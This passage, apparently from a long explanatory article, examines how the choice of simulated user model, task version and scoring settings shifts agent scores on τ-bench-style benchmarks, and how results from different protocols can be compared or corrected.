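Their training method, STAGPO, is meant to teach this. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, so asking for a missing date can be credited separately. After STAGPO training with masked replies, Qwen3.5-2B reached 76.8% on the booking tasks when tested with masked replies and 84.1% with full ones, compared with 72.0% and 78.7% for ordinary GRPO. The improvement carried over from masked to full replies, but it might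 not carry over to another user model, because gpt-oss-120b simulated the user throughout.

### Nine unfamiliar users

*MIMESIS* tests agents with more unfamiliar users than any of these studies. It introduces a 9-billion-parameter user model, also called MIMESIS. The researchers trained this model on human conversations, people's explanations of why they sent particular messages, and 13 awkward behaviours, such as adding requirements late or not answering a clarifying question. They then froze the model and used it as the simulated user to train a Qwen3-8B agent. They trained a second copy of the agent in the same way, but with GPT-5.5 as the user.

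The agents trained in five of UserRL's environments, which include travel planning, persuasion and a version of τ-bench. The test added three new environments and used nine user models that neither agent had met:

| Test user | Agent trained with GPT-5.5 | Agent trained with MIMESIS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.85 | 31.10 | +4.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.75 | 27.21 | +1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.53 | 29.73 | +3.20 |
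| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.33 | 30.88 | +4.55 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.51 | 28.21 | +3.70 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.59 | 29.76 | +2.17 |
| Osim-8B | 25.68 | 29.27 | +3.59 |
| HumanLM-8B | 26.96 | 30.67 | +3.71 |
| Sotopia-7B | 24.72 | 29.00 | +4.28 |
| Mean | 26.10 | 29.54 | +3.43 |

If MIMESIS had been the only test user, the second agent could have done better just because it had learned MIMESIS's habits. An improvement with one unfamiliar user would be better evidence, but that user might happen to behave like MIMESIS. Such a resemblance is much less likely to explain an improvement with all nine. The average improvement was 3.4 points both with the first five test users, which are general-purpose models, and with the last four, which are specialised simulators like MIMESIS. The agent trained with MIMESIS even did better with GPT-5.6, which presumably has more in common with GPT-5.5 than with MIMESIS.

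The nine results all compare the same two agents, though, so they are not independent. If one training run happened to go well, that agent would probably do better with every test user. Training several agents with each user model would show how much of the difference is luck.

The improvement also varied a lot between environments. In FunctionGym, the average over the nine test users rose from 6.3 to 20.5. In the environment based on τ-bench, it rose only from 14.1 to 15.6, and the agent trained with MIMESIS did better with five users, worse with two and the same with two. The overall scores combine environments with different reward scales, so they aren't success rates. One test user, Claude Opus 5, refused to play the person to be persuaded, so every agent paired with it scored zero in that environment.

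### From unfamiliar models to people

All nine test users are language models, so they may share habits that people don't have. An agent could do better with all nine by learning those habits.

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on 283 people, who each did a writing task with two assistants and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people showed no clear preference for it.

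In the earlier table, that second assistant improved by 12.0 points with the fine-tuned user, which was not used in its training. An assistant can therefore improve with an unfamiliar simulated user without improving much for people. The simulated user may not fully explain this difference. The same judge models scored those conversations and supplied the training rewards, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that they score highly, and the human study covered only writing. Even so, results with the fine-tuned user predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer, while results with the role-playing user were almost the same for both.

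People can be easier for agents to work with than simulated users. *UserRL* tested two of its trained agents with people in two guessing games, and both agents did better than with GPT-4o as the user. In one game, the larger agent's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 because people gave generous hints, while GPT-4o tended to answer only yes, no or maybe. But the test didn't compare agents trained with different users.

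Nobody has tested the two trained agents from *MIMESIS* with people, which would settle whether training with its user model helps them. The paper argues that this user model makes τ-bench about as hard as people do. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading general-purpose models playing the user, and its success rate with MIMESIS was much closer to the human figure. But 63.6% is exactly the rate that Zhou and colleagues found with people and a GPT-5.2 agent. If the human conversations come from that study, as seems likely, the comparison changes the agent as well as the user. GPT-5.5 might succeed more often than GPT-5.2 with people too, in which case a user model that holds it to about 64% is harder than a real customer.

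## When results from different protocols can be compared

When GPT-5.5 is tested with a simulated user and GPT-5.2 with people, both the agent and the user differ between the two results. The same is true when comparing scores from two papers that used different user models.

### One gap, two unknowns

Suppose one paper tests agent A with user 1, and another tests agent B with user 2 on the same tasks. The gap between their scores is

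D = R(A, 1) − R(B, 2).

Neither paper measured R(B, 1), agent B's score with user 1. Adding and subtracting it gives

D = [R(A, 1) − R(B, 1)] + [R(B, 1) − R(B, 2)].

The first bracket compares the two agents with the same user. The second is the effect of changing B's user. The papers provide only the sum of the two brackets, so a gap of 5 points could mean that A is 5 points better, that the agents are equally good and user 1 is easier, or that A is 5 points worse and user 1 raises B's score by 10 points. More tasks and more runs would measure D more precisely but wouldn't separate the brackets. Unlike the additive model, this equation makes no assumption about how the effects of agents and users combine.

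Suppose two papers test agents A and B with different simulated users, and A scores higher. As a rough test, if A's lead is larger than the most that changing the user could move B's score, A would still be ahead if both agents were tested with A's user. Changing the user can have a large effect. It moved GLM-4.5-Air's retail score by 23.7 points in the *Rufus-Air* experiments and GPT-5.5's by 29.8 points in *UserProxyBench*. A 10-point lead on retail tasks is therefore weak evidence that A is better if the papers used different user models, but a 40-point lead would probably remain with a shared user.

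### GPT-5.1 and HyperCLOVA X

*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* reports τ²-bench scores for three agents, one of them GPT-5.1, with both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 as the simulated user. Papers usually don't include a score for the same agent with a second simulated user.

| Agent | Retail, GPT-4.1 as user | Retail, GPT-5.1 as user | Telecom, GPT-4.1 as user | Telecom, GPT-5.1 as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
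| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | 71.6 | 67.2 | 65.1 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51.4 | 58.4 | 20.5 | 24.2 |

On retail tasks, the GPT-5.1 agent leads HyperCLOVA X by 6.5 points with one user and 6.4 with the other. But someone who took GPT-5.1's score from the second column and HyperCLOVA X's from the first would find a lead of only 2.0 points:

73.6 − 71.6 = (73.6 − 67.2) + (67.2 − 71.6) = 6.4 − 4.4 = 2.0.

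The opposite mix gives 78.1 − 67.2 = 10.9 points. Both calculations use the same agents and differ only in which users the agents are paired with.

Changing the simulated user affects agents differently, so a single correction can't make the scores comparable. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 as the user lowered these two agents' scores by about 4.5 points each but raised Qwen3's retail score by 7.0 points. In telecom, the same replacement turned GPT-5.1's 15.8-point lead over HyperCLOVA X into an 11.1-point deficit. HyperCLOVA X's developers conclude that their model underperforms GPT-5.1, which is true in five of the six comparisons, counting the airline tasks, but not in telecom with GPT-5.1 as the user.

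The number of runs is not reported. Qwen3's airline scores of 36.8 and 41.6 on 50 tasks are consistent with five runs of each task. If the other tasks were also run five times each, the 26.9-point change in the telecom gap is about eight standard errors, and the retail lead is about two and a half.

Wizwand's *Agentic Tasks on Tau2 Retail*, a ranking of published results from January 2026, lists the retail scores in a single column. Six of its ten rows name the user model, and all six come from this experiment. The other four rows, which don't name it, include two for gpt-oss-120b, at 76.5 and 68.4, and one for GLM-4.5-Air, at 71.9. GLM-4.5-Air's scores in the *Rufus-Air* experiments would put it first in this list with one user model and ninth with another.

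### What developers report

The original τ-bench paper used a GPT-4 model to simulate the customer. The sample command in the benchmark's instructions, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, uses GPT-4o, and the τ²-bench paper used GPT-4.1. Researchers who followed the standard example in different years would therefore have tested their agents with different simulated users.

Others choose their own user model. *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small models with several teachers, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user. *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026), a leaderboard run by OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many models, uses gemini-2.5-flash as the simulated user for every agent. The table shows what each source specifies.

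| Source | User model | User's prompt | Version of the tasks | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Printed | First τ²-bench release | Not given |
| *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 | Not given | Not given | 200 turns |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | "Latest release" | 300 steps |
| OpenRouter | gemini-2.5-flash | Not given | Apparently a corrected set | 200 steps |

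All four name the user model, but only Barres and colleagues give a dated version. A missing prompt matters less if the developers used the benchmark's own prompt, but then a reader needs the exact version of the code to find it.

For the official leaderboard, Barres and colleagues require each submission to cover every task in retail, airline and telecom, with the same user model and settings in all three. They don't prescribe which model to use, although their examples use GPT-4.1. The rule prevents a developer from choosing the most favourable user for each domain, but two entries can still have different users. Sierra marks entries that include full transcripts as verified, which means that someone has confirmed the reported score. Two verified scores may still not be comparable.

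Results sites and model announcements often don't identify the simulated user. Steel's τ-bench leaderboard has columns for the system, score, organisation, notes and source, but none for the user model. It advises readers to check the source before comparing organisations, since some scores come from developers' own model reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* describes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a weighted average of ten tests, including τ²-Bench Telecom, but doesn't name that test's user model. If the ten tests had equal weights, a change of user that moved an agent's telecom score by 27 points, as one did for HyperCLOVA X, would move its index score by 2.7 points.

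Protocols also differ in settings other than the choice of user model. The original τ-bench experiments ran the user model at temperature 1, while Barres and colleagues ran it at 0 in τ²-bench, so the two papers' pass^k figures probably reflect different amounts of variation in what the simulated customer writes.

Evaluators also count failed episodes differently. An agent that reaches the 200-step limit on OpenRouter scores 0 for that episode. Wang and colleagues exclude episodes that crash, including crashes caused by an agent's malformed tool call, and repeat the evaluation if more than 10% of episodes are missing. If 10% of episodes crashed, excluding them instead of counting them as failures would raise a score of 36% to 40%.

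### The tasks change too

*τ³-bench* is the current version of the benchmark, released on 18 March 2026 according to Barres. It added voice conversations and a banking domain, and Barres and colleagues list more than 75 corrections to existing tasks. Some of those tasks had incorrect expected actions, and others had constraints that were impossible to satisfy.

The corrections followed complaints from several groups. *SABER* (2025) found that annotation errors and underspecified tasks artificially limited how high τ-bench scores could go, and released a corrected version. Princeton HAL, a university project that evaluates agents, lists known problems with 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)* and takes its main results from *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves those tasks out. "Airline" can therefore refer to the original tasks, a repaired set or the 26 that HAL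 kept. With 26 tasks, the success rate measured in a single run has a standard error of 9 percentage points for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time.

According to a wiki article on τ-bench, its maintainers corrected 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks, then reran several models. Airline scores rose by about 14 to 20 points. Retail scores changed much less, from a slight fall to a rise of about 5.5 points.

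A correction of that size could by itself account for the 16-point gap between two GPT-5.1 scores on airline tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 64% in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, with either user model, and 80.0% on OpenRouter's leaderboard in November 2026. The first score dates from January, before *τ³-bench*. OpenRouter probably uses corrected tasks, since its dataset's name includes "verified". The two evaluations also used different simulated users, and may have used different reasoning settings for GPT-5.1, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

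Correcting a task can also change the simulated user. Some corrections clarified what the customer wanted or added instructions for what to do if a search found nothing suitable. These details are part of the private instruction, so the customer may behave differently even with the same user model and general guidelines.

Older and newer scores are easier to compare in telecom than in the other domains. Wang and colleagues write that the release they used, with the 75 corrections, kept the telecom tasks from τ²-bench. The user model still has to be the same, since replacing it changed HyperCLOVA X's telecom score by 27 points.

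A date is not enough to identify a benchmark version precisely. AISBench, a testing toolkit, also records the commit, a code that identifies one exact state of the benchmark's software. It dates that commit to February 2025, four months before τ²-bench was released, so the date must be wrong. The commit still identifies the right files. But AISBench lets whoever runs the test choose the user model (its sample configuration enters "qwen3" for both the agent and the user), so two people could follow the same instructions with the same tasks and still get different simulated users.

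Newer agents tend to be tested with newer user models and corrected tasks, so a chart of published airline scores over time would probably exaggerate how much agents have improved.

### What each claim requires

Whether two scores are comparable depends on what someone wants to conclude from them.

**How well one agent does.** A score such as 73.6% on retail tasks describes an agent under one protocol. It can be compared with a score from another report if the following match:

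- the dated version of the user model, its prompt and its temperature
- the exact version of the tasks and the tools
- the limit on turns or steps
- the scoring, including what happens to episodes that crash.

If two protocols differ, their scores should not be compared unless there is evidence that the difference hardly matters. A claim meant to hold across simulated users should be tested with several of them. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 73.6% on retail tasks with one simulated user and 78.1% with another, and reporting both scores is more informative than reporting either alone.

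**Which of two agents is better.** This needs a shared protocol, but it doesn't have to be a perfect one, because a level shift doesn't change the order. The steps are:

1. Look for an experiment that tested both agents under the same protocol. If there is one, use its gap and ignore higher scores from elsewhere.
2. Check whether either agent trained with the user model in the test. If so, familiarity could give it an advantage even though the protocol is the same, and a different user is needed.
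3. Compare the gap with the noise. Under the assumptions used earlier, four runs of τ²-bench's retail tasks can reliably detect a difference of about 8 points.
4. Check whether the order holds with other user models. If nobody has tried any, the ranking applies only to the one in the test.
5. If no experiment tested both agents, estimate how far a change of protocol could move either score. Unless the gap is larger than that, the two results don't establish a ranking.

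GPT-5.1 and HyperCLOVA X pass the first step in both retail and telecom. In retail, GPT-5.1 leads by about the same amount with both users, so it is probably the better agent for those tasks, though two users aren't many. In telecom, the only clear finding is that the agents' order depends on the user. Averaging the two results would hide this by putting GPT-5.1 ahead by 2.4 points.

A score with a simulated user isn't enough to show how often an agent would succeed with people, however carefully the developers describe the protocol. Either people have to use the agent, or scores with the simulated user must already have predicted people's success with similar agents on similar tasks. Agreement between several user models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all be more patient or more forthcoming than people. If neither condition is met, the score only supports a claim about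 success with simulated users.

### Fixing one user model

If everyone uses the same simulated user, results become easier to compare without adding conversations to an evaluation. OpenRouter keeps its user model fixed for this reason, explaining that changing it "shifts absolute scores". Everyone also has to use the same prompt and tasks, or results that share a user model will seem more comparable than they are.

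Testing every agent with the same simulated user makes comparisons consistent, but the choice of user can still unfairly favor some agents. The *Rufus-Air* results suggest that INTELLECT-3 would rank above GLM-4.5-Air on a benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4 as the retail customer, but below it with Sonnet 5.

The simulated user's mistakes also limit how high agents can score. In the τ²-bench audit, GPT-4.1 made critical errors in 13% of airline conversations when simulating the user, so even a perfect agent would score about 87%. This matters more as agents improve, because the user's mistakes make up a growing share of the remaining failures. On OpenRouter's airline leaderboard, the top 20 of 141 entries score between 76.7% and 80.0%. OpenRouter takes the remaining failures as a sign that agents can still improve. Agents could presumably avoid some of these failures, but OpenRouter also reports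 that its simulated user sometimes ends conversations early or leaks its private instructions, so other failures may be outside the agents' control.

If a provider withdraws the model that simulates the user, nobody can test a new agent under the old protocol. The provider can also change the model behind an undated name, which is harder to notice. The wiki article recommends recording dated model names and keeping full transcripts for this reason. Researchers can apply a new scoring rule to old transcripts, but they can't use them in place of the simulated user to test a new agent, which will ask different questions and need different answers.

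An open-weight user model avoids this problem, since anyone can keep a copy and run it on their own hardware, but it can still become outdated. A model that simulated customers well enough to test the agents of 2025 may make too many mistakes for the evaluation to distinguish between the agents of 2027, and the maintainers would then have to replace it.

### A shared reference agent

If the user model has to change, maintainers can test some agents with both the old and the new one. The same idea can link two papers. Suppose both include agent C. An estimate of B's missing score is

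R(B, 1) ≈ R(B, 2) + [R(C, 1) − R(C, 2)].

This assumes that changing the simulated user affects B exactly as it affected C. No new runs are needed if both papers already tested C. Otherwise, someone has to run C under one more protocol. At the prices in the τ²-bench paper, where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user, four runs of all 279 tasks would cost about $160.

The estimate is exact if changing the user shifts every agent's score by the same amount. Otherwise, its error is the difference between the effects on B and C. In the HyperCLOVA X results, that model's retail score fell 4.4 points when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1 as the user. Applying the same drop to GPT-5.1 as an agent predicts a fall from 78.1 to 73.7, close to its actual score of 73.6. Applying it to Qwen3 predicts 47.0, but Qwen3 scored 58.4. In telecom, HyperCLOVA X gained 27.2 points, and adding that to GPT-5.1's 80.9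 predicts a score of 108.1%, which is impossible.

In a larger test, Yano and colleagues ran seven agents on two Japanese versions of the retail tasks, their own J-tau and the earlier SEATau. The two versions differ in the simulated user's prompt and in the translation, so switching between them is a bigger change than replacing the user model alone.

| Agent | J-tau | SEATau | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
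| Kimi-K3 | 49.1 | 69.0 | +19.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.7 | 41.2 | +5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.6 | 74.9 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.1 | 66.7 | −8.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.7 | 62.9 | −12.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.2 | 37.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.1 | 69.0 | −16.1 |

Five of the seven agents scored lower on SEATau, even though its simulated user caused fewer failures. Kimi-K3 rose from sixth place to a tie for second. With gpt-oss-20b as the reference agent, the correction would predict 35.7 for Kimi-K3 on SEATau, 33 points below its actual score.

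Across all possible pairs of agents, using one agent to correct the other's score gives an average error of 14.5 points, which is worse than the 11.8 points from leaving the score uncorrected. Using the average change of the other six agents gives an error of 11.5 points, only slightly better than no correction.

The method works better when a new user affects agents in similar ways. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4 as the retail customer in the *Rufus-Air* experiments, all four agents gained between 7.3 and 23.7 points. Correcting one agent's score with another's change would have cut the average error from 16.7 points to 8.3, which is still too large for ranking agents with similar scores.

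A single reference agent gives only one estimate of how much scores change between protocols, so it can't show whether the correction holds for other agents. Using two or three quite different reference agents would at least help reveal a problem. The correction is more believable if their scores change by similar amounts, but if one rises by 20 points and another falls by 16, the protocols can't be linked this way.

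### A panel of user models

Testing each agent with several user models shows directly whether the ranking depends on the user model. This doesn't have to cost more than repeated runs with one user model. On τ²-bench, four runs with one user model and one run with each of four user models each require 1,116 conversations, which cost about $160 per agent at GPT-4.1's prices. Running every task four times with all four user models would cost about $650 per agent.

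If each agent runs only once with each simulated user, an unusual score could be noise or an interaction between that agent and that user. The four runs also no longer measure how consistently an agent deals with one customer, so their pass^4 isn't comparable with the usual pass^4. A reasonable compromise is to run the whole panel once and then repeat only the pairings that could change the ranking.

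A panel of user models fails when its members are too similar. Three Claude Sonnets, for example, may share habits that a GPT or Qwen user lacks. A very weak user model causes a different problem, since its own mistakes could hide the differences between agents. Developers should therefore check how well a model keeps to the user role before adding it to the panel, without looking at which agents score higher with it.

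Evaluations that average scores over several user models should also report the score with each one. If a provider withdraws one of four user models, agents tested before and after can still be compared on the other three. If only the average were published, the earlier and later scores would no longer be comparable. Separate scores also let two research groups with different sets of user models compare their results for any model that both used.

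### A smaller human sample

None of these remedies shows how well an agent would perform with people. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 participants to test one agent, which is too many to recruit for every new model. A smaller sample can still answer a limited question, such as roughly how often an agent succeeds. For an agent that succeeds about 64% of the time, 100 independent conversations with people give a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and 350 give about 5.

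A sample that size can reveal a large inflation in the simulated score, but it is of little use for ranking similar agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two agents, researchers would need about 360 conversations per agent, or fewer if giving both agents the same tasks makes the comparison more precise.

Researchers can get more out of a small sample by combining it with simulation. They would run the simulated user on every task, choose some tasks at random for people, and use those to estimate how far the simulation is off:

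estimated success with people = simulated success on all tasks + (people's success − simulated success on the sampled tasks).

Suppose an agent succeeds 78% of the time with simulated users on all tasks. On a sample of these tasks, it succeeds 76% of the time with simulated users and 62% with people. Its estimated success rate with people on all tasks is then 78 + (62 − 76) = 64%. This estimate is more precise than one from the human sample alone if the agent tends to succeed on the same tasks with both kinds of user. If it doesn't, the simulation may only add noise.

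The tasks have to be a random sample, because choosing them by how often the simulated user succeeded would bring back the regression to the mean that affected Seshadri and colleagues' comparison. The estimate will also be too low if participants misread their instructions more often than real customers misunderstand their own wishes.

The correction also applies only to the agent that people used. Subtracting the same 14 points from another agent's score would assume that the simulated user inflates both agents' scores equally. That would be the reference-agent method with people as user 1. Providers can withdraw a fixed user model but not the human conversations, so researchers can use the conversations to check each new simulated user for as long as the agent remains available.
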